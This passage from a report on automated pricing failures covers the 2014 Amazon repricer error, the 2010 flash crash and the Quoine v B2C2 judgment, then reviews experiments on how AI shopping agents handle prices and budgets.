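Morris also writes that small sellers sometimes raise the price of an out-of-stock item to something outrageous because that is quicker than taking the listing down. They rely on every buyer to refuse. An automated buyer that accepted any price would order an item the seller does not have, and would then depend on the seller or the marketplace to cancel the order.

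### Paying more in an emergency

Few documented cases involve many people paying a price that an algorithm had pushed far too high. The best-sourced one happened three days after the RepricerExpress failure, on 15 December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney and people rushed to leave the area. Uber's surge pricing, which automatically raises fares when requests outnumber available cars, took effect. Bajekal reported in Time that fares were four times the usual rate, with a minimum of A$100 a ride.

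Uber's own account confirms that some riders accepted the higher fares. In *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), the company said that it had been wrong not to stop surge pricing immediately, had since fully refunded all the higher fares from earlier that day, and had made rides out of the centre free. CNN Money (2014) linked the reversal to a backlash on social media, so in this case public attention helped end the high prices and get riders their money back.

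The Uber case comes closer than the fly textbook to testing whether people will refuse an extreme price, because the riders urgently needed something scarce. But the fares rose with people's requests and would have fallen with fewer of them, so this was not a repricing spiral. The increase was also far smaller, at four times the normal fare, compared with millions of dollars for a textbook. Uber did not say how many riders paid or how many saw the fare and declined, so the case shows that people in a hurry will accept a steep automated price, but not how often.

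### What case reports leave out

None of these cases shows what share of the shoppers who saw a wrong price went on to buy. Amazon could have counted how many shoppers saw a penny price on 12 December and how many bought, but its public statement included neither number. Tweets can't be used to work out the share either, because the shoppers who closed the page without buying did not tweet about it.

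The sellers estimated their own losses within days, while several were consulting lawyers. Le Corre gave a range of £50,000 to £100,000 because he could not yet work out what he had lost. Some sellers probably valued stock at its selling price, which overstates what it would cost them to replace. Several predicted bankruptcy, but the news reports appeared too soon to show whether any closed.

Reporters also heard about this failure because the price was a penny, there were many victims and Christmas was two weeks away. Their coverage gives a sentence or two to a 2012 failure at another repricer, which lasted 15 minutes and reportedly affected 100 merchants. Smaller errors may be discussed only on forums. In *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, a thread on Amazon's forum for sellers, one seller describes a repricer that deducted a nonexistent delivery charge and sold £6 items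 for 67p. The seller made over 300 sales and expected to lose £2 or £3 on each, or roughly £600 to £900 in total. Errors of that size could be common, and could together cost more than the famous ones, without newspapers reporting them.

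## Financial cases in which automated orders traded at absurd prices

Traders on financial exchanges often tell a broker or a program to buy or sell at the best price available, and software completes the trade before they see the price. By contrast, the buyer who ordered 95 board games on the evening of the Amazon penny prices could see that they cost 99p each. The price on an exchange is normally close to that of the last trade. But on 6 May 2010 some American shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, and on 19 April 2017 software on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore bought ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market rate. Unlike the fly book, which nobody bought at its absurd price, the shares and ether were actually sold at theirs.

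### Orders that leave the price open

An exchange matches buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. The trial judgment in the 2017 case, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), distinguishes limit orders from market orders. A limit order caps the price a buyer will pay or sets the lowest price a seller will accept, but it may wait a long time for a match. A market order has no such limit, so it goes through at once.

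If the best offer is too small to fill a market order, the rest of the order moves on to the next best, and so on up the order book. Suppose a buyer places a market order for 300 shares in a company that trades at around $40. The book holds 100 shares at $40, another 100 at $40.05, and then nothing until an offer at $100,000. The first 200 shares cost $8,005 and the last 100 cost $10 million.

Offers like that last one were common in 2010 because a rule required market makers, firms that earn money by continuously offering both to buy and to sell, to keep a price on each side of the market. According to The TRADE, a market maker that didn't want to trade could nominally comply by posting a stub quote, such as a bid of a penny or an offer at $100,000. Regulators banned the practice after the crash. Firms posted stub quotes expecting nobody to accept them, much as some small online sellers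 put outrageous prices on items they have run out of, but a market order trades at the best price available, however bad it is.

### 6 May 2010

According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they suddenly dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly.

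That fall was too small to explain the absurd prices, which came from a second crisis that began in individual shares at about 2.45pm and was mostly over by 3pm. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report as finding that liquidity, the supply of offers near the going price, "completely evaporated" in some securities. Market orders in those securities used up the remaining orders in the book and reached the stub quotes. They traded at prices as low as a penny a share, a near-total loss for the seller, and as high as $100,000, a huge loss for the buyer.

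About 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2.40pm and 3pm. More than 98 per cent of them traded within 10 per cent of their 2.40pm prices, so fewer than 40 million traded further away. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, that took place more than 60 per cent away from earlier prices. Less extreme trades stood, so the rule, like a buyer's price cap, did not protect against losses within its limit. An investor whose $40 share sold for $15 would have got it back, while one whose share sold for $17 would have lost $23. FOW points out that investors who sold at depressed prices could have lost a lot of money even though the overall figures look mild.

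The damage was concentrated in exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share. In preliminary figures, the SEC (2010) counted 326 affected securities, of which 227 were exchange-traded funds, though these funds made up only about a tenth of the securities on the market. About 27 per cent of these funds had cancelled trades, mostly at stub quotes. Only 12 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 were affected, and none of the 30 in the Dow Jones.

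A market order is filled without comparing the price to the value of the fund's investments. A program that made this comparison should have been able to recognise a penny as the wrong price, because shares in such a fund are worth roughly as much as the investments inside it. Adding up those investments would have given the program a reference from outside the fund's own order book. The total would have been rough because prices were moving fast, but it wouldn't have come to a penny.

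### How far algorithms caused the crash

In trade journal headlines about the regulators' report, FOW blamed a big trade in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, while WatersTechnology blamed the algorithm that did the selling (*Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). In a CFTC meeting transcript (2010), a speaker summarised the report as concluding that a large sell order in a very turbulent market set off a chain reaction.

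These accounts are compatible. A firm wanted to sell, a program carried out the sale, and other programs reacted to it. WatersTechnology quotes the report's warning that such interaction "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets". But it also describes how firms that normally fill customers' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the public market that afternoon, which added to the demand for offers when they were scarcest.

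The regulators' earlier, preliminary findings pointed to causes that had little to do with sophisticated software. According to Compliance Week, these included stub quotes, differences between exchanges that slowed trading on some while it continued on others, and the use of market orders and stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order, one of the simplest forms of automated trading, is a standing instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. If it then becomes a market order, it sells at whatever price is available, with no minimum. An investor may have set it weeks earlier and not be watching when it executes.

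So the crash is good evidence about what happens to orders without a price limit, but weaker evidence about automation itself. An investor who typed in a market order at 2.46pm was no safer than a program, because the screen showed the price of the last trade, not the next one. The sources don't show how many of the 20,000 cancelled trades began with a person at a keyboard, but in either case nobody had a chance to turn down the price. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* reports the SEC's finding that trades against stub quotes made up a significant proportion of the trades at extreme prices that were later cancelled.

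Cancelling the trades made some officials uneasy. The speaker at the CFTC meeting said that when a regulator breaks trades, "we have no choice but to question whether we have failed in some manner". Still, the exchanges had the power to cancel the trades, and they used it. Seven years later, a cryptocurrency exchange also cancelled trades and lost in court.

### Quoine's missing offers

Quoine ran a digital currency exchange in Singapore and was also the main market maker there. Its chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that it accounted for about 98 per cent of market-making trades. Its Quoter Program collected prices from four other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's own offers. The trial judgment and the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describe how the program failed and what followed.

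On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems as a security measure but overlooked the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. This should have triggered an error message, but that type of message was switched off, so Quoine learned of the failure only after the damage was done.

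For six days, trading in ether was slow enough for the offers already on the order book to keep it going. Customers accepted those offers and few new ones replaced them, so by the evening of 19 April the book was, in Lozada's words, "abnormally thin".

That was dangerous because some customers traded with borrowed money. Quoine lent them ether and held the other assets in their accounts as security. To check whether a borrower could still repay, the exchange's software calculated the cost of buying back the borrowed ether from the offers then on the order book. This test is sensible when the book is full. Suppose a customer has borrowed 100 ether and the book holds 100 at 0.04 bitcoin each, so buying them back would cost 4 bitcoin. If the book holds only 50 at 0.04 and the next 50 are at 1 bitcoin each, it would cost 52 bitcoin. The customer now looks insolvent, although the price of ether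 hasn't moved on any other exchange.

At 11.31pm GMT the software calculated that one borrower, the trading firm Pulsar Trading Capital, no longer had enough security. It began closing Pulsar's position by placing market orders to buy ether, which the terms allowed without warning to the customer. The first purchases cost 0.03949 bitcoin per ether, and the price rose gradually to 0.04233, when Quoine's old offers ran out. The orders then took offers from traders other than Quoine at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin, including Pulsar's own offer at 0.07.

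The orders were still incomplete at 11.52pm, when B2C2, a market maker, offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin each. Nobody was offering less, so the exchange matched the orders with B2C2's offers. A minute later it began closing the position of a second borrower, Yu Tomita, and matched some of those orders with B2C2's offers too. The Court of Appeal counts 13 trades at these prices and the trial court counts seven, but both give the total as 309.2518 ether for about 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, that ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin.

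Pulsar's account held about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange took more than 3,000 from it, leaving a negative balance. In court, Lozada blamed poor design and admitted that the software should have checked the balance first. Even that crude spending limit would have prevented over 99 per cent of the overpayment, because the exchange would have spent only the 13.5 bitcoin in the account and pursued the rest of the debt separately.

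A price limit would have done even better. With a limit of 0.044 bitcoin, 10 per cent above the going rate, the orders would have bought all of Quoine's remaining ether and nothing at a higher price. However, the loans would have stayed partly unpaid until more sellers appeared. Exchanges use market orders to force-close positions because they want their money back immediately, and here Quoine was hurrying in response to a shortage it had caused.

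### A price chosen for emergencies

B2C2's software normally took the 20 best offers on the order book, ignored very small ones, and calculated its own price from the rest. It would have stopped working if there were no offers to use. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he gave it a fallback price, which he called a deep price, to calculate from when the market supplied no other.

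Boonen had changed the price twice. It began close to infinity, then became a general figure for all currencies that happened to equal about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 he set it at 10 for ether specifically. Quoine's expert witness thought the reduction suspicious, since an exchange was less likely to reject a lower price, which made a trade more likely. Boonen accepted that he had wanted a price that exchanges wouldn't reject. He said that he was protecting the firm against unusual markets and bugs in its own software, and that the price had to be "sufficiently advantageous so that B2C2 would not regret it". The trial judge believed him and described the choice as opportunistic but not sinister.

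The expert also called the fallback prices stub quotes. The judge struck out that part of his evidence because it raised a new issue too late and went beyond the questions the experts had been asked, but the comparison is economically fair. The dissenting judge in the appeal observed that offers at the fallback price had apparently gone out to the exchange regularly and that other traders had ignored them. Like the stub quotes of 2010, the fallback price did no harm until a market order arrived and there was nothing else to buy. Unlike the traders who posted those stub quotes, Boonen had thought about what would happen if somebody accepted his price, and he wanted his firm to profit if they did.

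B2C2's software contained an internal benchmark of $50 for ether that would have exposed the error. Before sending an offer, it multiplied the amount of ether by this benchmark to check the size of the sale. By that measure, B2C2 sold about $15,500 worth of ether that night. It received bitcoin worth about $3.7 million, at the rate of $1,200 per bitcoin that appears elsewhere in the software's settings. The check was meant to stop B2C2 from selling too much ether. It did not cover how much the buyer paid, and B2C2 had no commercial reason to limit that.

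### The morning after

Nobody at either firm saw the trades as they happened. B2C2's two human traders monitored the software only during London business hours. At 6.15 the next morning, roughly six hours after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Lozada also learned of the trades on 20 April. Pulsar pressed him to cancel them, and he did that day, taking the bitcoin back from B2C2's account and returning the ether.

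Before the reversal, the absurd trade had already led B2C2's program to sell about 1,000 bitcoin on nine other exchanges, slightly under a third of the amount it had received. These were ordinary trades with buyers who had nothing to do with the original error, and they happened before the people involved had agreed that anything was wrong.

Someone could have intervened during the six days when the Quoter Program placed no new orders, but no price was abnormal then. The trades at 10 bitcoin came about 20 minutes after prices became abnormal. Quoine was technically able to undo those trades the next day by changing entries in its database, and the lawsuit was about whether it was allowed to.

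### Why the reversal was a breach of contract

B2C2 sued Quoine and won. The Court of Appeal upheld the main result in February 2020 by four judges to one. B2C2's case rested on the exchange's terms, which described the filling of an order as "irreversible". Quoine argued that this term bound only its customers, but the majority found nothing in the wording to exempt the exchange.

On 22 March 2017, four weeks before the trades, Quoine had also posted a statement of risks on its website, which warned that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The court held that this did not entitle Quoine to cancel the trades, for two reasons. First, customers had no way of knowing that a page about risks had changed their contract. Second, even if it had, the clause covered only errors in which the system produced a price that the customer hadn't intended. B2C2's software had offered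 exactly the price in its settings, and the exchange's software had bought at the best available price, as designed. The majority did not accept that Quoine could check whether other people's trades were reasonable and cancel those that weren't.

Quoine also asked the court to read into the contract an unwritten term allowing it to reverse trades at abnormal prices after a technical failure. A court can do that only where a contract leaves a gap. This contract had no gap on this point because it already stated that filled orders were final.

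The judge didn't order Quoine to return the bitcoin to B2C2, because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial that he thought this would be too harsh. He left the compensation for a later hearing. The Court of Appeal also overturned his finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The borrowers escaped the immediate loss, but Quoine, which had caused the failure, became liable to B2C2 for an amount still to be decided. A count of losses that leaves out cancelled trades would miss that liability.

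### Who knew about the mistake

Quoine's main defence was that the trades had never been valid. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail in two ways if one side is mistaken about an important term. The contract is void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under a more flexible rule, from the branch of law called equity, a court can set the contract aside if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake and the other side behaved unconscionably.

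Both versions depend on what somebody knew, but nobody knew what was happening at 11.52pm. The majority therefore looked at the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so whatever it did followed from his choices. The court asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

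The answer to both was no. Boonen had thought a trade at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in detail how it might happen. He knew that an error could be one cause, but not that it would be the only one. He knew nothing about the failed Quoter Program, and there was no sign that he had thought about borrowers whose positions an exchange might forcibly close.

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two legal scholars whom the court quoted, had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. They feared that firms trading by algorithm would escape the rule altogether. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. It also took into account what the programmer learned after writing the code, up to the moment of the trade. A firm that discovers a fault in the market and leaves its program running to profit from it therefore can't defend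 itself by saying that it knew of no fault when the code was written.

The majority also faulted Quoine's defence because the borrowers weren't mistaken about the price in the legal sense. They had mistakenly believed that the exchange would work properly. The court compared this with a buyer who accepts a stranger's offer because a third person, in Quoine's position, has told the buyer something false. The sale stands if the stranger had no part in the falsehood.

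### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the contract gave Quoine no right to cancel and that the stricter rule about mistakes didn't apply. But he thought the majority's test for the programmer was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to believe in advance that every possible sale at 10 bitcoin must result from an error. Hardly anyone who sets a price for unforeseen emergencies would believe that, because they don't know what might cause a sale at that price.

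Mance would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trade. The answer was easy here, because Boonen himself had blamed a breakdown in an email. The majority had treated the email as irrelevant, because he wrote it after the trades, and even as a sign of good faith. Mance considered it the best evidence in the case. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have allowed the trades to be set aside.

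His conditions were that a court should protect outsiders who had bought the bitcoin in good faith, and should consider whether the party losing the bargain had relied on it. He thought neither prevented a reversal here, because B2C2 hadn't argued that its overnight sales should prevent one. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, since the same failure could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

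The two opinions differ on whether a person should get a chance to refuse a trade after the software has accepted it. According to the majority, firms that choose to trade by algorithm give up that chance unless their contract preserves it. Mance would have restored it for trades that no sensible trader could defend. His approach works well at 250 times the market rate. It would be much harder to apply at twice the market rate, where traders might honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. An exchange would then have to wait for a court to decide. The majority's rule is more predictable, but it is harsh on people like the borrowers, who neither wrote the terms nor placed the orders.

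### From exchanges to shops

The table sets the two financial cases beside the Amazon failure of December 2014, in which people did the buying.

| Case | Who set the price | Who traded at it | Time until a person noticed | Was it undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, 6 May 2010, over 60% from earlier prices | Often market makers, through stub quotes | Investors whose orders had no effective price limit | Probably minutes, as it was the middle of the trading day | Yes |
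| Shares, 6 May 2010, less extreme prices | Other traders with offers still on the book | Investors who traded during the crash | Probably minutes | No |
| Quoine, 19 April 2017 | B2C2's software, from a fallback price | Quoine's software, for two borrowers | About six hours | Yes, but the court held that this was a breach of contract |
| Amazon UK, 12 December 2014 | A failure at RepricerExpress | Human shoppers | Within about an hour | Mostly, but some goods shipped |

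Automated orders accepted absurd prices and alerted nobody, as people who worry about automated buyers would predict. But three features of the financial cases made the losses larger than they would usually be in a shop.

Market orders, which set no price limit, are the most important difference between an exchange and an online shop. On an exchange, the price can change between the moment someone places an order and the moment it goes through. An online shop normally shows a price before the buyer pays, so even a simple program can check it. A program that reorders printer ink from the cheapest seller, with no maximum price, is close to a market order, but its owner can fix that by adding a maximum, just as an investor in 2010 could have used a limit order. Exchanges have reasons to offer orders without a limit because some traders need to close their positions quickly, whereas someone buying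 ink can generally wait a day.

The two customers at Quoine were forced to buy because they had borrowed money. Neither had asked for ether at 11.52pm, and the software bought an amount based on their debts rather than on what they could afford. A shopper's software usually has to get a payment approved, and very few cards would cover a textbook at $18.65 million, but a payment limit is much less help against one at $500. Ordinary trade has forced buyers too. A seller who has promised a customer something it doesn't yet own, as Eisen suspected bordeebook had done, must either buy it or break the promise.

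Speed matters mainly after the sale, when a seller may still have time to stop delivery. Quoine's exchange settled trades instantly, and B2C2's software was selling bitcoin elsewhere within hours. A parcel takes longer, but the extra time was of little use to the Amazon sellers of 2014 because they couldn't get anyone to halt the warehouse. A shop selling downloads or other goods that arrive immediately is closer to Quoine's position.

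The majority's reasoning in Quoine's case may also apply to shops. In *Digilandmall.com*, a 2005 case about an online shop's mistaken price, the Singapore courts refused to hold the seller to the bargain because each buyer actually knew of the mistake. If the Quoine reasoning applied, a buyer whose program bought a £599 phone for a penny during routine restocking might keep it, since the programmer had no such mistake in mind. A buyer whose program was written to hunt for pricing errors probably could not, because the program's purpose would be to exploit mistakes. Under the same test, a seller who set an absurd price in the hope of catching careless software would be in a weaker position than Boonen was.

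This reasoning may not extend to AI agents, because both courts relied on the programs being deterministic, so that their behaviour could be traced to a programmer's decision. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". An AI agent may accept a price that neither the firm deploying it nor the company that built the model chose, and the Quoine judgments don't settle whose knowledge would count in that case.

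At Quoine, a program lost its source of prices, the warning was switched off, and another firm's program supplied a price meant for emergencies. This original fault didn't require an exchange or borrowed money. An online seller's repricer faces the same problem when its rivals sell out or its data feed fails. If it is set to charge its maximum price when it has no competitor to follow, it will offer the next buyer that price, even if the seller never expected anyone to pay it.

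## Experiments on how AI agents respond to prices as buyers

The programs that traded ether on Quoine's exchange followed fixed rules, so a court could work out from the code what they would do at any price. An AI agent's behavior can't be worked out from its code in this way, so researchers offer the agent the same purchase many times, change the price or the budget, and count its choices. Several groups have done this since 2025. Most measured whether agents got a good deal, and some gave the agent no way to refuse a bad one.

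### Bargaining under a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent buy products from another. They collected 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and homes with their retail prices, and used GPT-4o to estimate what each had cost the seller. They gave the buyer the retail price and a budget, and instructed it to get the lowest price it could and reject any deal above the budget. The agents bargained for up to 30 rounds while GPT-4o tracked the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted.

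Each of nine models tried to buy 50 products from every model, including itself, at five different budgets, for a total of 2,250 attempts per buyer. The budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the seller's estimated cost. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the highest budget was $32,394 and the lowest about $17,277. At the lowest budget the buyer should have walked away, because the seller had instructions not to sell below cost.

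Zhu and colleagues used two measures of a bad purchase. The out-of-budget rate is the share of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, in which the buyer accepted a price above its budget. The overpayment rate is the share of completed deals in which the buyer paid more than the retail price. An agent can overpay without exceeding its budget, such as by paying $30,000 for the Camry on a budget of $32,394.

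| Buyer | Over budget, all negotiations | Over budget, three lowest budgets only (our calculation) | Paid above retail when its budget was high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% | Sometimes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% | Sometimes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% | Sometimes |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% | No |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% | No |
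| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% | Sometimes |

No model went over budget when the budget equalled or exceeded the retail price, so all the violations came from the three lower budgets. If the overall rates weight the five budgets equally, the rates at those three are five-thirds of the overall rates, as shown in the third column. This may explain why the paper's text reports that GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B both went over budget in more than 10 per cent of cases, while its table gives only 6.25 per cent for GPT-3.5.

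Agents stayed within the higher budgets, but this is weak evidence that they refuse bad prices. A seller hoping to get close to the retail price rarely asks for more than a buyer with a retail-sized budget can pay, so the buyer has little to refuse. A better test is when the seller wants more than the buyer may spend. In that situation, even o3, the strongest negotiator of the nine, agreed to an over-budget deal about once in 22 attempts. Some weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, also kept bargaining until the rounds ran out after the seller had stated a final price. Their owners lost no money on the product, but this is another sign that the agents have difficulty walking away.

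These failures weaken the case for automated buyers, which depends on a program rejecting every price above its cap. A fixed rule always does this, but an AI agent that has only been told its cap usually does, with some exceptions. Software that compared the agreed price with the budget before paying would have blocked every over-budget purchase in the experiment, whichever model was bargaining.

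The models tested are now outdated. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a personal computer. Zhu and colleagues worry that shoppers may rely on such small models while large merchants pay for better ones. When GPT-3.5 or one of the two Qwen models bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from itself.

Newer models did well on a simpler budget test. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents had to pick a fitness watch for at most $25, or toilet paper for at most $10, from a page on which only one product qualified. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in 4 per cent of trials, and six other models, most of them newer, never failed. But no seller tried to persuade these agents to spend more, so the result doesn't show that the bargaining problem has gone away. Each model also had only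 about 100 trials, and a model that fails 3 per cent of the time would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

### When the seller learns the budget

Overpayment in the bargaining experiment often began when the seller asked early on what the buyer could spend. Many buyers revealed their budgets, although their instructions discouraged it. The seller then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted without objecting. The highest budget was 1.2 times the retail price, so a buyer that stayed within it could overpay by at most 20 per cent.

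Buyers with more to spend also bargained less. Zhu and colleagues found that they tended to accept the first price below their budget, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. A generous cap therefore leads the buyer to pay more even when the agent respects it. Here the seller deliberately aimed for the cap because the buyer had revealed it, although a price can also settle just below a cap by chance.

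An agent can reveal its owner's limit without stating a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones and another act as the seller, with five products priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer had a confidential maximum of between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered or an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment. The researchers had assigned each description a maximum price in the same range. A third copy then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

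The confidential figures stayed fairly well hidden. The average estimate was $111 for customers with a $50 maximum and only $222 for those with a $500 maximum, rising by about 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. With the descriptions, it ranged from $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile, rising by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the assigned maximum. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, possessions and circumstances from the conversations barely helped. The estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the way the agent shopped was enough to reveal the customer's budget. For the student, it asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, while for the audiophile it asked technical questions and did not object to a price of $399.99.

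Alavi and Nozari modelled the confidential-budget half of their study on the earlier bargaining experiments, but they don't report how often the agent refused a price or paid too much. The seller also couldn't exploit what it learned, because its prices were fixed apart from a discount of up to 10 per cent. The study therefore shows that a seller's software could estimate what price a customer will tolerate, but leaves open how much an agent would then pay. A repricer with such estimates would have no reason to raise its prices into the millions. It could set each price just below the buyer's limit, where a cap would never block the purchase and the price wouldn't look strange to an onlooker.

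### Choosing from a page of offers

In a study published in August 2025 and revised that October, Allouah and colleagues tested agents in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for goods such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The agent looked at a screenshot and put one product in the cart. The researchers instructed it to select a product to purchase, so it couldn't leave without buying. The experiment can therefore show whether an agent finds the better price, but not whether it would decline to buy if all the prices were bad.

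In the simplest price test, the eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper. An agent choosing at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 63.7 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 25.8 per cent, GPT-4.1 in 9.3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5 per cent. With a 10 per cent discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 32.5 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 1.2 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Newer models mostly did better, and larger price gaps were mostly easier to spot. One exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which failed to choose the cheapest listing in 4.3 per cent of trials when all eight prices varied at random, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the average.

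The main experiment used eight different products per page and randomly varied their prices, positions, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature affected the agent's choice. We calculated the first two rows of the table from their estimates, for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
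|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing it if its price doubles | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if told to ignore position and put price first | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Price rise that a move from the bottom row to the top would offset | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Price rise that an "Overall Pick" label would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that an extra 0.1 in the rating would offset | 35% | 67% | 28% |

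All three models preferred cheaper products, about as strongly as human shoppers do in earlier studies of brands. But a place in the top row offset a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4, and an "Overall Pick" label offset an even larger increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These effects multiply in the researchers' formula, so a product with both advantages could cost about four times as much as one with neither and be equally attractive to Claude Sonnet 4. For the other two models, it could cost about three times as much. The exact multiples are doubtful because they extend the estimates beyond most of the prices tested. Still, if a spiral began with a product that had a good position and a label, these agents might well have kept buying it for several rounds.

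The agents' choices depended heavily on their owners' instructions. Telling the agents to put price first made their choices three to six times as sensitive to price, and the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect. Telling them only to ignore a product's position on the page did little to reduce the effect of position for two of the models and only partly reduced it for the third. The same agent can therefore respond very differently to price depending on whether its owner asks for "a good stapler" or a cheap one.

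Updating the model can also change what an agent buys. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The agent switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row, and some products' share of its purchases rose or fell by around 25 percentage points, although nothing in the shop had changed. A firm that had tested how its agent responded to prices would have needed to test it again.

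### Taking the first offer

An agent on a shop page sees every price at once, which is a premise of the case for automated buyers. But when agents have to ask each seller for a price, comparing prices takes more work, and they may not do it.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The customers' agents didn't know at the start which businesses could meet the request or what they charged. Leading models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The researchers estimated that a fast response gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better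 quality did.

This shows that software won't necessarily compare offers just because it can. A seller's program can reply instantly, and if the buyer's agent pays before a second proposal arrives, it has no other offer to check the price against. But the finding is about speed and quality, so it doesn't show how high a first price could go before an agent held off buying. Preventing the agent from paying until it has collected several proposals could plausibly remedy the bias without depending on the model.

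### Traders who can work out the right price

The strongest evidence that AI agents refuse bad prices comes from experimental asset markets, where people are notoriously bad at doing so. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, repeated a classic design with AI agents. Each trader began with four shares and 100 units of cash and traded for 30 periods. Each period, cash earned 5 per cent interest and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout. A trader who paid more could expect to do worse than by holding cash, and could refuse by not buying.

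The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market, and 19 markets with human traders. They measured mispricing by the average squared gap between the price and 14. Taking the square root gives a typical gap in the same units as the price:

| Traders | Typical gap from the true value of 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
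| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash to below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price across markets) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

GPT-3.5 did worst among the models here and nearly worst at keeping to a budget, but even it stayed far closer to the right price than people did. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed the six models, with four copies of each. Two stayed near 14, and the third produced a bubble with a lower peak than the human average. Three runs of each kind of market are too few to show how often bubbles would form.

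Agents evidently don't always keep prices near the true value. In a later paper, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which also used a share worth 14, prices rose above that value in the early rounds and later fell back in both settings tested. Trading tended to be heaviest around the price peak, so agents bought many shares at inflated prices when they could have held back.

Refusing to overpay was also easier in these markets than in ordinary shopping, because the rules contained everything a trader needed to calculate the right price. People with the same rules still overpaid, which is a point in the software's favour. But a shopping agent isn't told the true value of an out-of-print textbook. It has to rely on what it learned in training, what its owner told it and the sellers' asking prices.

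### What an agent takes as a normal price

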